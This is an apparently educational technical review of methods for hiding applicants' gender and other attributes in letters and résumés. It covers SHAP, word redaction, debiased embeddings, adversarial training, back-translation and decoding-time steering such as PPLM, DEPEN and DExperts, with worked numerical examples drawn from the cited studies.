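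Suppose a letter has two gender cues, "delightful" and "warm". A classifier gives a 31% probability that the applicant is a woman with neither word, 51% with only "delightful", 41% with only "warm", and 55% with both. Adding "delightful" raises the probability by 20 points if it is added first and by 14 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 17 points. For "warm" the increases are 10 and 4, so its value is 7. The two values add up to the full 24-point rise. Deleting one word at a time from the full letter would give only 14 and 4, because the remaining word provides some of the same evidence.

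Calculating SHAP values exactly requires testing every combination of words, and a 20-word text has more than a million, so in practice software estimates the values. Even the estimates can be slow to compute. Alexander and colleagues computed SHAP values for all their letters with two smaller models, but for only 100 letters with the larger Llama 2. SHAP values also describe a particular classifier, and if it is poor at recognising gender, the words it relies on most may be poor cues.

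Different techniques can give opposite results about which gender a word suggests. Alexander and colleagues took ten words from a TF-IDF ranking and masked them one at a time. For four of them, the change in the classifier's predictions contradicted the ranking. "Leadership", "research" and "support" were relatively more frequent in letters for women, yet they pushed the classifier towards predicting a man. "Rotation" had the opposite pattern. One possible reason is that the TF-IDF ranking scores each word on its own, while a classifier also uses the words around it. The direction matters only if the rewriter replaces the word instead of deleting it, because a rewriter that wrongly treats "leadership" as a male cue may pick a substitute that leans further towards women.

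### Deleting, masking or substituting

Deletion is the easiest way to remove a cue, but it can make a sentence vague. The nationality rules of He and colleagues deleted "extracurricular" from a letter about a student's interest in "extracurricular activities" because the word suggests an American student. The edited sentence mentions only a keen interest in activities.

Masking replaces each revealing word with a neutral marker. Readers can see that something is missing, but a letter with many markers is hard to follow. Alexander and colleagues consider their masked letters more suitable for machines than for people.

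Replacing a word keeps the sentence readable but may change its meaning. To find implicit cues to nationality, He and colleagues listed the 100 most common two-word phrases in letters for each of four nationality groups and looked for phrases that appeared on only one list. They then replaced "intellectual curiosity" with "ability" and "solid foundation" with "understanding". The first replacement no longer says that the student is curious, which an admissions committee may care about.

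All three edits go wrong when a word is a cue only in some contexts, as "beautiful" is. "Children" was more common in residency letters about women, but in a paediatrician's letter it may refer to the patients. A program could check which noun an adjective describes before changing it, but someone would have to write a rule for each ambiguous word. Simple rules leave most of these cues in the text, and when He and colleagues tested theirs, a classifier could still identify the applicant's gender 74% of the time.

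### Removing 40,000 cues from résumés

Parasurama and Sedoc applied the whole procedure to 709,000 résumés from eight US IT firms, with records of each applicant's gender and whether the firm called them back. Men and women often have different occupations, so a classifier could guess gender from job titles and skills alone. To limit this, the researchers paired each man with a woman who had the same degree level and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. The matched sample contained 348,000 résumés, half of them women's.

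They first measured leakage with logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, which ignores word order. They then switched to BigBird, a BERT-like transformer for long documents, which can also use context and style. They ranked the cues BigBird used by SHAP value and removed more and more of them.

| Removed from the résumés | Classifier | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, before matching | Word counts | 0.88 |
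| Nothing, after matching | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also the 29 gendered words | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same items | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the top 1,000 cues | BigBird | 0.78 |
| Also the top 10,000 cues | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the top 20,000 cues | BigBird | 0.64 |
| Also the top 40,000 cues | BigBird | 0.54 |

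The AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.82 when the researchers used a different classifier on the same text. A rewrite that hides the attribute from a simple classifier may therefore not hide it from a better one, and language models have improved greatly since 2021.

Removing hobbies made almost no difference. That may be specific to IT résumés, or the list of hobbies may have been incomplete, since "ballet" remained one of the strongest cues that an applicant was a woman. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added such details to résumés without names and found that language models inferred gender mainly from leisure and extracurricular activities, and ethnicity from the languages listed.

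Parasurama and Sedoc also trained BigBird to predict which applicants would get a callback. Its performance began to decline after they had removed between 10,000 and 20,000 cues, when the AUC for gender had fallen to about 0.70. After they removed 40,000 cues, gender was almost impossible to guess, but the screening model was useless.

These figures understate the leakage because the researchers did not retrain the gender classifier after removing the cues. It had learned to rely on the removed words and was never trained on text where only the weaker cues remained. It may also have failed simply because the stripped résumés were unlike its training data. Someone who wanted to recover gender could train a new classifier on stripped résumés and would probably do better than 0.54, so a proper test of leakage requires retraining.

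Parasurama and Sedoc appear not to have retrained the screening model either, so the drop in its performance is probably exaggerated too. If retrained on stripped résumés, it might have learned to use the evidence that remained. The figure of 0.70 is therefore a poor guide to how much gender information an office can remove without harming its decisions. We can be more confident that the early removals did little harm to the screening model's performance and that the later ones took away words it relied on.

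### Why debiased word vectors barely helped

Another method leaves the words in place and removes gender from the numbers that represent them. BERT gives a word a different embedding in each context, but older systems such as word2vec give it one fixed list of numbers, called a word vector. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that these vectors contain stereotypes and proposed a way to remove them.

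They subtracted the vector for "he" from that for "she", the vector for "son" from that for "daughter", and so on for ten pairs of words. They then calculated the single direction, *g*, that best captured the ten differences. The amount of gender in another word's vector, *w*, is its projection on that direction, *w·g*. For a word that ought to be neutral, such as "receptionist", they removed this part:

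w′ = w − (w·g) g

They then rescaled the result to its original length. A further step adjusted pairs such as "he" and "she" so that every neutralised word was equally close to both.

When Parasurama and Sedoc replaced ordinary word vectors with debiased ones, the AUC for gender fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) had already found the likely reason in *Lipstick on a Pig*. Debiasing removes one direction from 300-dimensional vectors, and most words keep their old neighbours. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on the vectors of 1,000 of the 5,000 most strongly biased words originally, and tested it on the other 4,000. It identified a word's original gender association 98.3% of the time before debiasing and 88.9% afterwards.

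A résumé classifier can use the same neighbourhoods. It learns from résumés with known genders, so it doesn't need "he" and "she" as reference points. If "ballet" and "skincare" are common in women's résumés, it can learn that nearby words also suggest a woman. Bolukbasi and colleagues recognised part of this problem, which they called indirect bias. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed about two-thirds of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest the "softball" end of the line between "softball" and "football", but "bookkeeper" still was.

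### What remained in the residency letters

Alexander and colleagues tested word replacement on recommendation letters and, unlike Parasurama and Sedoc, retrained their classifiers after each change. Because most of the letters are for men, they emphasise macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for women and men so that both groups count equally. Each group's F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For women, precision is the share of letters labelled "female" that are for women, and recall is the share of women's letters that are labelled "female".

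When only the names were replaced, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached a macro F1 of 0.999. After the researchers changed all male terms to female ones, its score fell to 0.577, with an accuracy of 63%. RoBERTa, another variant of BERT, scored 0.553, and Llama 2 scored 0.561.

Alexander and colleagues describe the 63% accuracy as well above chance, but it is below the base rate of 69%, so it provides no evidence of leakage. The recall figures do show a weak signal of gender. DistilBERT labelled 40% of the women's letters "female", compared with 26% of the men's. If the letters contained no trace of gender, the two percentages would be about the same. The test set had roughly 280 letters for women and 620 for men, so a gap of 14 points is unlikely to be luck.

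The leakage may be greater than this suggests, because the classifiers processed at most 512 tokens of each letter (roughly the first 400 words) and the researchers retrained only part of DistilBERT.

Alexander and colleagues then looked for implicit cues. They used SHAP and, separately, TF-IDF to select the ten strongest nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender, and masked them. DistilBERT's macro F1 fell from 0.577 to 0.550 with the SHAP words masked and to 0.563 with the TF-IDF words masked. RoBERTa's fell from 0.553 to 0.550 with SHAP and to 0.530 with TF-IDF. The test set had so few women's letters that changes of this size could easily be noise.

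Llama 2's macro F1 fell much further, from 0.561 to 0.408, when the SHAP words were masked. But its accuracy rose from 61% to 69%, and its average recall was exactly 0.5. These are the scores of a model that labels every letter "male". Such a model has a recall of 1 for men and 0 for women, which averages 0.5. Its precision is 0.69 for men and counts as 0 for women, and the average of 0.345 matches the figure that Alexander and colleagues report. The scores are almost the same with the TF-IDF words masked. Llama 2 had stopped distinguishing between the letters, perhaps because the masking removed its cues, or perhaps because the training had failed. The other two models still found some signal in the same masked letters, so Llama 2's drop can't be taken as a measure of how well the masking worked.

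Some of the remaining signal comes from the letters' topics. Alexander and colleagues sorted the letters' sentences into 251 topics and gave a classifier only the list of topics in each letter. It reached a macro F1 of 0.55, close to the 0.577 that DistilBERT reached with the text itself. Replacing "delightful" with a neutral adjective doesn't remove a topic that writers raise more often for women.

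## Adversarial training and back-translation

Adversarial removal and back-translation rewrite whole sentences, so neither needs a list of cues. Adversarial removal uses an attribute classifier to guide the changes, while back-translation rewords the text without identifying cues. Some researchers have combined the two.

### Training an encoder to defeat a classifier

The usual design has three networks. An encoder converts the letter into embeddings, which together are called the encoding. A decoder is trained to reproduce the letter from the encoding, and an attribute classifier, called the adversary, is trained to predict the applicant's gender from it.

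Training needs a loss for each task, a number that is higher the worse the network does. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the adversary gives the correct gender a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.11, and if it gives 0.5, its loss is 0.69. The adversary is trained to minimise its own loss, L_adv. The encoder and decoder minimise a different quantity, in which L_rec is the loss for reproducing the letter:

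L_rec − λ L_adv

The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary does badly, and λ sets the size of the reward.

After each batch of letters, the software calculates how much the loss would change if each of a network's internal numbers, or weights, rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradient, and the software moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a simple way to train all three networks at once. They wanted an image recognition network trained on one kind of image to work on another. Their gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the encoding forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so the same calculation improves the adversary and adjusts the encoder in a way that makes the adversary worse.

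Suppose that raising one of the encoder's weights would lower the reconstruction loss at a rate of 0.1 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.2, because the weight helps encode the applicant's gender. The encoder is trained to minimize the reconstruction loss minus λ times the adversary's loss, which changes at a rate of −0.1 + 0.2λ as the weight rises. If λ is 0.3, the rate is −0.04, so training raises the weight and the encoding reveals more about gender. If λ is 1, the rate is +0.1, so training lowers the weight. A small λ therefore lets the encoder keep any cue that helps reproduce the letter, while a large λ makes it discard whatever correlates with gender, including evidence of merit, so the decoder can no longer reproduce the letter.

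If the encoding contained no information about gender, the decoder's letter couldn't contain any either, because the encoding is the decoder's only input. The letter would then have all the drawbacks of full independence. In practice, training rarely removes all the information about gender from the encoding.

### Why the cue comes back

The decoder is trained to reproduce the original letter. If that letter begins "She is a delightful colleague", writing "The applicant" instead of "She" counts as a mistake, like any other wrong word. So the decoder learns to use any faint traces of gender left by the encoder. Even without those traces, training would not favor neutral wording, because it hardly appears in the originals. The decoder's best guess would be the more common pronoun, which is "He" in a pool that is 69% male.

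How much the decoder copies also depends on its design. Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) report in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* that a decoder with access to a separate embedding for each input word tends to replace individual words and copy the rest, while one given a single embedding for the whole sentence changes the style more easily but loses content. They compromised by merging the embeddings of every five neighbouring words.

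He et al. tried adversarial training on their admissions letters, but gender remained almost as easy to predict. The system changed "This lovely girl" to "this excited girl" and left "Her" at the start of the sentence. In another letter, it replaced "adorable" with "third", which hides the cue but makes no sense.

Nobody could have predicted that "adorable" would become "third", because no step in the training selects words. The reversed gradient slightly changes thousands or millions of weights, each of which affects the embeddings of many words. Someone using a lexicon can read the list beforehand, but someone using adversarial training can only learn what will happen to "found the error" by running the letter through the system and comparing the two versions. A second training run with different starting weights might treat the phrase differently.

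### What a fresh classifier recovers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that an encoder's output can still reveal an attribute when the adversary trained to predict it does no better than guessing. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets for simple tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet was positive or negative, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. Each group made up half the data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. By the end of training, the adversaries' accuracy was between about 49% and 54%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, using the same design and data as the adversary.

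| Attribute and task | Fresh classifier, no adversarial training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Race, positive or negative tweet | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race, whether the tweet mentions another user | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender, whether the tweet mentions another user | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age, whether the tweet mentions another user | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training cut the fresh classifier's advantage over guessing by about half for race, but by very little for gender. One likely reason is that the adversary is trained on an encoder that keeps changing, while the fresh classifier is trained on a finished one. Elazar and Goldberg also found that tweets contained rarer words when fresh classifiers consistently predicted the writer's race correctly. Training seldom updates a rare word's embedding, so the encoder has little chance to learn to remove what the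 word reveals. In an admissions file, the name of a small women's society could still reveal the applicant's gender for the same reason.

Training against five adversaries at once lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy somewhat, from 58.5% to 54.1% for gender, and from 56.0% to 54.8% for race in the first task. With ten adversaries, the encoder failed to learn its main task.

Those encoders only had to keep enough information for a yes-or-no answer, but a rewriter's encoder has to keep enough to reproduce every word, so the attribute can survive in more places. Subramanian and colleagues tested such an encoder by trying to hide a text's sentiment. As they raised λ from 0 to 10, the adversary's accuracy fell from 89% to 52%, but a fresh classifier's fell only from 94% to 85%. At λ = 0.1, the adversary's accuracy was 58%, while the fresh classifier's was 94.5%, slightly higher than without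 adversarial training. Sentiment may be harder to hide than gender because it is often the main point of the text.

The problem persists with newer models. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to summarise hospital notes. They used gradient reversal to try to hide the patient's recorded race in one embedding, that of the last token before the model starts writing, and used fresh classifiers to choose which stage of the training to keep. Race became almost impossible to predict from that embedding, but it remained much easier to predict from the average of all the tokens' embeddings. A decoder that uses every token could therefore still recover it.

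*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found, in models that don't read text, that the failure is more likely when the attribute correlates with what the network has to predict. A rewriter meets this condition because its decoder has to predict the words of the letter, and many of them correlate with gender.

### Translating into French and back

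In back-translation, one system translates the English text into a pivot language, such as French, and another translates it back. The method needs no labels or adversary. Translation systems favour common wording, so a writer's unusual phrases tend to disappear. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) uses this effect to separate a text's style from its content, with Japanese as the pivot because languages unrelated to English tend to produce more varied paraphrases.

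The choice of pivot language makes a large difference. *Preventing Author Profiling through Zero-Shot Multilingual Back-Translation* (Adelani, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested six on online reviews written by men and women. A classifier predicted the reviewer's gender with an F1 score of 88 from the original reviews, 82 after back-translation through German and 72 after back-translation through Japanese. But the Japanese versions were further from the originals, scoring 35 out of 100 on a measure of shared words and synonyms, compared with 52 for German. "This hotel seems to be very poorly run" came back from Chinese as "This hotel looks terrible." A classifier would still label the review negative, but the complaint about how the hotel is run is lost. A letter that lost its reasons for praise in this way would be of little use to a committee.

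These tests concern the author's gender. A recommendation letter is written in the referee's style, but the applicant's gender shows in the pronouns, nouns and topics, which a good translation preserves. Adelani and colleagues acknowledge that the word "husband" would remain in the phrase "me and my husband".

Back-translation suits an applicant's own essay better, because phrasing can reveal the writer's first language. In *IDT*, Faustini, McIver and colleagues (2024) tested translation into French and back on sentences from essays by English learners, who had 11 different native languages between them. It changed the predicted native language while preserving the predicted topic in 44% of the sentences that the classifiers had originally got right. The equivalent figure for the gender of people writing reviews was 12%. Part of the difference may be that the native-language classifier was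 right about only 38% of the original sentences, so small edits could easily change its answer.

### A translator with a privacy penalty

In *Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2019) added an adversary to the round trip. They trained the model that translates back into English to reproduce the original text while defeating a classifier. A weight, α, serves the same purpose as λ. The classifier takes as input the decoder's internal numbers for the words it is producing, so the penalty acts closer to the final text than a penalty on the encoding does.

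They also tried a penalty that needs no adversary. They trained a separate translator on the texts of each group, for example one on women's reviews and one on men's, and penalised the main translator for disagreeing with them:

penalty = max over groups *a* of Σᵢ | log P(yᵢ) − log Pₐ(yᵢ) |

Here P(yᵢ) is the probability that the main translator gives to the *i*-th word, and Pₐ(yᵢ) is the probability that group *a*'s translator gives it. If the main translator gives "yummy" a probability of 0.06 and the men's translator gives it 0.02, the word adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the sum for men. If both give "delicious" 0.20, that word adds nothing. Training therefore favours words that both groups would use.

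The results for reviewers' gender were as follows. GLEU measures how many word sequences the rewrite shares with the original.

| Version | Classifier's accuracy for gender | GLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | – |
| Plain back-translation | 72.5% | 45.1 |
| Adversary, α = 1 | 72.5% | 44.1 |
| Adversary, α = 2 | 70.2% | 40.3 |
| Adversary, α = 5 | 66.8% | 23.0 |
| Group translators, α = 1 | 71.8% | 44.2 |
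| Group translators, α = 100 | 70.7% | 40.9 |

Most of the early gain came from translation alone, and the weakest adversary added nothing to it. When the two penalties changed the text to a similar degree (the adversary at α = 2 and the group translators at α = 100), they also hid about the same amount. Hiding more meant losing more of the text. On a second collection, of comments to US politicians, the adversary at α = 5 reduced the classifier to exactly 50% because every rewritten comment was empty.

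In examples from Xu and colleagues, plain back-translation kept "yummy" and "girlfriend", while the penalised versions used "delicious" or "amazing" and "friend". Their classifier was a logistic regression on 3,000 common words. They appear not to have retrained it on the rewritten text, so its accuracy probably understates the leakage.

When He and colleagues rebuilt the adversarial version and ran it on admissions letters, it hid little of the applicants' gender. It also changed "Her desire for perfection" to "His desire for perfection", which made the letter false rather than neutral. This probably happened because "her desire" and "his desire" are both "son désir" in French, so the French doesn't show which pronoun to use when the text is translated back into English. In a book review, the same system changed "a new sibling" to "a new brother and sister", so back-translation can also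 add gendered words where there were none.

### Editing against two classifiers

Faustini and colleagues found adversarial back-translation hard to train. On one set of reviews it suffered mode collapse, producing much the same output whatever the input. Their alternative, IDT, edits single words instead of generating a new text. It uses two classifiers, one for the attribute to hide and one for the information to keep. For a letter, these could be an attribute classifier for gender and an outcome classifier for admission.

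IDT first scores how much each word contributes to each classifier's prediction. It selects the words that matter for the attribute but not for the outcome, and finds possible replacements with similar word vectors. It tries these replacements, first changing one word and then more, and accepts only those that are the same part of speech as the original. It then picks the version that most strongly fools the attribute classifier. Faustini and colleagues tested that version on separate classifiers trained on different data.

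On reviews labelled with the writer's gender, IDT changed the predicted gender and preserved the predicted star rating 45% of the time, compared with 12% for back-translation with or without an adversary. It changed about 5% of the words, while plain back-translation changed about 70%. But human judges rated the fluency of IDT's sentences 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for adversarial back-translation. IDT also made some wrong replacements that the rating and topic classifiers didn't detect. For example, "parcel hero", apparently a courier's name, became "parcel entertainer", and an idea that was "not transported to the students" became "not traced to the students".

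IDT's success rate also depended on the test classifier. On gender, it fell from 45% to 26% when that classifier used a different type of network.

A higher success rate isn't always better, either. If IDT always changed the answer of a classifier that chooses between two genders, the classifier would be wrong about every text it had originally got right, and anyone who noticed could reverse its answers. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this danger in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*. In descriptions of medical cases, they replaced every cue they had found to the patient's sex with its opposite. A language model then misjudged the sex of 74% of the patients, and by some measures the text looked more private than a redacted version. When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the correct sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77. IDT's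 edits don't follow a simple rule like this, so they would be harder to reverse, but a classifier trained on edited texts might still learn to do it.

Biased records are also a problem because IDT leaves a word alone if it matters to both classifiers. If past committees marked women down, "she" helps to predict rejection as well as gender, so IDT would keep it. An office would have to remove explicit cues like this first.

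### Redaction before the round trip

Petkova (2025), in *Gender and Ethnicity Bias Mitigation in Automatic Recruitment*, combined redaction, which she calls scrubbing, with back-translation. She used FairCVtest, a set of 24,000 résumés, each with a short biography and two suitability scores, one deliberately biased by gender. She removed names, titles and pronouns from the biographies, replaced words such as "fireman" and "mother" with "firefighter" and "parent", and used Google Translate to translate the text into French and back. She then trained one model on the original biographies and another on the rewritten ones, both to predict the biased scores.

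| Measure | Original biographies | Rewritten biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Women among the top 100 | 23% | 44% |
| Women among the top 10 | 10% | 50% |
| Gap between men's and women's score distributions (KL divergence) | 0.237 | 0.015 |
| Average error against the biased scores | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| Average error against the unbiased scores | 0.050 | 0.049 |

The average error against the unbiased scores hardly changed, even though the ranking became much fairer. To see how this can happen, suppose half the candidates are women and the biased scores take 0.1 off each woman's true score. A model that can recognise gender reproduces the penalty, so its error is 0.1 for women and zero for men, an average of 0.05. A model that can't recognise gender takes 0.05 off everyone, so its average error is the same, but it ranks the candidates in the right order.

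Petkova didn't test redaction on its own, so her results don't show whether the round-trip translation contributed anything. The same treatment didn't significantly improve results for ethnicity, which the biographies contained little information about.

Most of the effect may have come from redaction. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) compared redaction with adversarial training, using recruitment biographies. Redaction brought men's and women's scores closer together, and the models remained about as good at picking the right candidates. With BERT embeddings of the unredacted biographies, the adversarially trained model found 94% of the men who belonged in the top 100 but only 49% of the women. The model apparently still used cues that redaction would have deleted.

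## Steering the model while it writes

Decoding-time steering doesn't change a model's weights, as adversarial training does, so an office can strengthen, weaken or switch off the steering without retraining. The simplest methods directly change the probabilities of possible next words, while others change the internal activations that produce those probabilities.

### Penalising flagged words

Weighted decoding multiplies the probability of every flagged word by a factor below 1. He and colleagues flagged the words that their attribute classifier relied on and set the factor to 0.2.

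Suppose a model is rewriting a sentence about a "girl", and "girl" is the only flagged word. For the next word, the model gives "girl" a probability of 0.5, "student" 0.3 and "man" 0.2. The penalty cuts "girl" to 0.1. Dividing each number by the new total of 0.6, so that they add up to 1 again, gives about 0.17 for "girl", 0.50 for "student" and 0.33 for "man". The neutral word is now more likely, but so is "man", which is twice as likely as "girl". The rewrite may therefore change the applicant's gender instead of hiding it. This happened in one of the admissions letters, where weighted decoding turned a "lovely girl" into a "young man".

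Flagging both "girl" and "man" makes the probabilities 0.23 for "girl", 0.68 for "student" and 0.09 for "man". "Girl" is still 2.5 times as likely as "man", so a gendered word that still appears is as strong a clue as before. A factor of zero would block both words, but then the model couldn't mention a man the applicant treated.

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, met the same problem when they used weighted decoding to control a chatbot. Penalising question words such as "how" also discouraged statements such as "I'm learning how to knit". They describe the method with a general formula, in which the model picks words by their score:

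score(*w*) = log P(*w*) + Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(*w*)

Each fᵢ is a feature of the word *w*, such as whether it is on a list or how rare it is, and λᵢ is that feature's weight. Multiplying a flagged word's probability by 0.2 is the same as giving the feature "is flagged" a weight of log 0.2, or −1.61. Moderate weights changed the chatbot's replies as intended, but extreme weights produced nonsense, and the weight at which this happened varied from reply to reply. An office might therefore struggle to find one factor that suits every letter.

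The features also have to describe single words, so penalizing "delightful" has no effect on "charming", and no list of words can capture a topic or a style.

### Following a classifier's gradient

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered with a classifier instead of a list. Their method, PPLM, combines two probabilities. One is p(*x*), the probability that the language model gives to a text *x*. The other is p(*a*|*x*), the classifier's estimate of the probability that *x* has an attribute *a*, such as a positive tone. By Bayes' rule:

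p(*x*|*a*) ∝ p(*x*) p(*a*|*x*)

A text that scores well on both is fluent and has the attribute. Nobody can score every possible text, so PPLM approximates the formula one word at a time.

A language model stores numbers for each word written so far, as part of its hidden states, and uses them to choose the next word. Before each choice, PPLM adjusts these numbers, usually 3 to 10 times, using the classifier's gradient to make the attribute more likely. It then recalculates the word probabilities. PPLM changes only the numbers for the current text, not the model's weights.

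The classifier has to score a word that the model hasn't chosen yet. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so PPLM gives the classifier an average of the candidate words' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities.

Without further limits, the text soon becomes unnatural, because odd wording can satisfy a classifier too. PPLM therefore adds a penalty for moving the word probabilities too far from the original ones. It also mixes the steered probability p̃ with the original probability p before drawing a word:

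p̃^γ × p^(1−γ), with γ between 0.8 and 0.95

If steering has raised a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.2, a γ of 0.9 reduces it to about 0.12 before rescaling. The reduction is much larger for a word whose probability under the original model is close to zero.

Dathathri and colleagues asked people to judge whether passages had a requested tone, positive or negative. Plain GPT-2 produced the requested tone in 19% of passages, and PPLM did in 40%. The figure rose to 74% when the program also wrote several versions and kept the one that the classifier scored highest. Fluency fell from 3.5 out of 5 to 2.8 with PPLM alone, and to 3.3 with the selection step. In a direct comparison, weighted decoding produced the requested tone 19% of the time, compared with 61% for PPLM with selection.

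In similar tests on topics, PPLM made related words more likely even when they weren't on the list that defined the topic. Dathathri and colleagues say weighted decoding did worse because it changes only the output probabilities, which doesn't have this effect. Using PPLM to steer a rewriter away from "delightful" could therefore also make "charming" less likely.

### How DEPEN combines masking and steering

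PPLM continues a text while pushing it towards a chosen attribute. He et al. adapted PPLM to rewrite an existing text so that it favours no attribute but keeps its content. Their method is called DEPEN ("Detect and Perturb to Neutralize").

DEPEN first trains BERT to classify the attribute from single sentences. Each sentence takes the label of its letter, so even "We met in 2015" counts as a "female" sentence if the letter is about a woman. DEPEN then uses the classifier's attention scores to rank words by how revealing they are, and masks the top *k*%.

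The invented sentence about the delightful colleague has 22 words, so at 20% DEPEN would mask four. If it picked the right ones, the result would be:

> ___ is a ___ colleague, and in ___ first term ___ found the error that had spoiled two years of our measurements.

BART, a network with an encoder and a decoder, then fills the gaps. He and colleagues train it on pairs of masked and original sentences, which can come from any collection of letters. Like the decoder in adversarial training, BART learns to reproduce the original, so it puts back "She" and "delightful" whenever the rest of the sentence makes them likely.

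To counteract this, the software keeps the encoder fixed and changes the decoder's hidden states so that the classifier predicts the applicant's gender with less confidence. It alternates between changing the states and recalculating the words until the text is neutral enough.

### The neutralising loss

The steering needs a number that measures how far a prediction is from neutral. He and colleagues start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Let *C* be the number of classes and *p*ₐ the probability that the classifier gives to class *a*. In a uniform prediction, U, every class has a probability of 1/*C*. The divergence between U and the actual prediction is:

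KL(U‖*p*) = Σₐ (1/*C*) log[(1/*C*) / *p*ₐ] = −(1/*C*) Σₐ log *p*ₐ − log *C*

The last term, log *C*, is the same for every text, so it makes no difference to which text is best. Dropping it leaves the neutralising loss:

L = −(1/*C*) Σₐ log *p*ₐ

If the classifier gives "female" 0.9 and "male" 0.1, the loss is −½(log 0.9 + log 0.1), or 1.20. If it gives each 0.5, the loss is log 2, or 0.69, which is the lowest possible value for two classes. With four nationality groups, the minimum is log 4, or 1.39.

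The loss is also 1.20 when the prediction is 0.1 for "female" and 0.9 for "male", so flipping the gender does not reduce it. This is the main difference from ordinary PPLM. Using ordinary PPLM to hide "female" by making "male" more likely would push the prediction for "male" past 0.5 and produce a letter about a man.

DEPEN's push weakens as the text approaches neutrality. A two-class classifier converts a raw score into the probability *p* of "female". The loss changes with that score at a rate of *p* − 0.5, which is 0.4 when *p* is 0.9, 0.1 when *p* is 0.6, and zero when *p* is 0.5. Below 0.5 the rate is negative, so the push reverses.

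The target can be each group's share of the applicants instead of a uniform 1/*C*. The loss would then be lowest when the prediction matched those shares, such as 69% male and 31% female.

The loss has no term that preserves the outcome signal. The discovery survives in the example only because "found the error" stays unmasked and BART has learned to copy unmasked words. If DEPEN masked "found", BART might write "fixed" or "reported" instead, and the loss would be the same for all three words if they revealed equally little about gender.

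### Why masking and steering need each other

If DEPEN only masked words and let BART refill them, BART would fill the gaps with the most likely words. These might include "He" or a near-synonym of the original cue, and any cue left unmasked would help BART infer the applicant's gender. In the admissions letters, masking alone left gender predictable about 75% of the time.

Steering without masking hid gender but produced sentences that had little to do with the originals. One likely reason is that "She" was still in the input, and the decoder was very likely to copy it. Preventing this takes a large change to the hidden states, which can also stop the decoder from copying the other words. When "She" is masked, several words fit the gap, and a small change may be enough to make "The applicant" the most likely choice.

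He and colleagues give a different reason: this version used an ordinary BART model that they hadn't trained to refill masked sentences. Because the comparison changed both the masking and the model, it doesn't show how much of the damage came from leaving out the masking.

### Small models that steer a large one

A third approach uses pairs of small language models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained one small model, the expert, on text with a desired quality and another, the anti-expert, on text without it. At each step, they combined both with a large model:

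P̃(*w*) ∝ P(*w*) × [P⁺(*w*) / P⁻(*w*)]^α

Here P is the large model's probability for the word, P⁺ is the expert's and P⁻ is the anti-expert's. α sets how strong the steering is. Suppose the large model gives "delightful" a probability of 0.10, the expert gives it 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.08. The ratio P⁺/P⁻ is 0.25, so before rescaling, "delightful" falls to 0.025 when α is 1 and to about 0.006 when α is 2. The software chooses only from words that have a reasonably high probability under the large model, which helps keep the text fluent.

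Liu and colleagues used the method mainly to make GPT-2 less offensive. They generated 25 continuations of each harmless prompt, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 13%.

In *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to stereotypes. For gender, they trained the anti-expert on 505 stereotyped sentences from Reddit and the expert on 505 sentences that reversed the stereotypes. Training took about five minutes. Steering modestly reduced how often Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, preferred the stereotyped word to its opposite, from 67% to 62%, where 50% would mean no preference.

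The method could also make a letter false. Tong and colleagues suspect that their training sentences taught the small models to avoid the word "nurse" instead of making it equally likely for men and women, as intended. If an applicant worked as a nurse, such steering might change the occupation given in their letter.

Hiding gender raises a more basic problem, because the expert would have to be trained on neutral letters and nobody has a collection of them. An office could train one small model on women's letters and another on men's, but steering away from the women's letters would mean steering towards the men's. A penalty on words that the two models disagree about would avoid this. Xu and colleagues did something similar with their group translators.

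Both research teams built their systems for open generation, in which a model continues a prompt with no original text to preserve. Liu and colleagues made a first attempt at rewriting, with BART as the large model. BART received the original sentence, but the small models received only the words written so far, so they had no information about what the rewrite had to keep. When steered towards a positive tone, the system shortened a review that praised the food and complained about rude staff to "A very nice restaurant". Liu and colleagues concluded that rewriting would need "more innovation".

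### Steering methods since 2024

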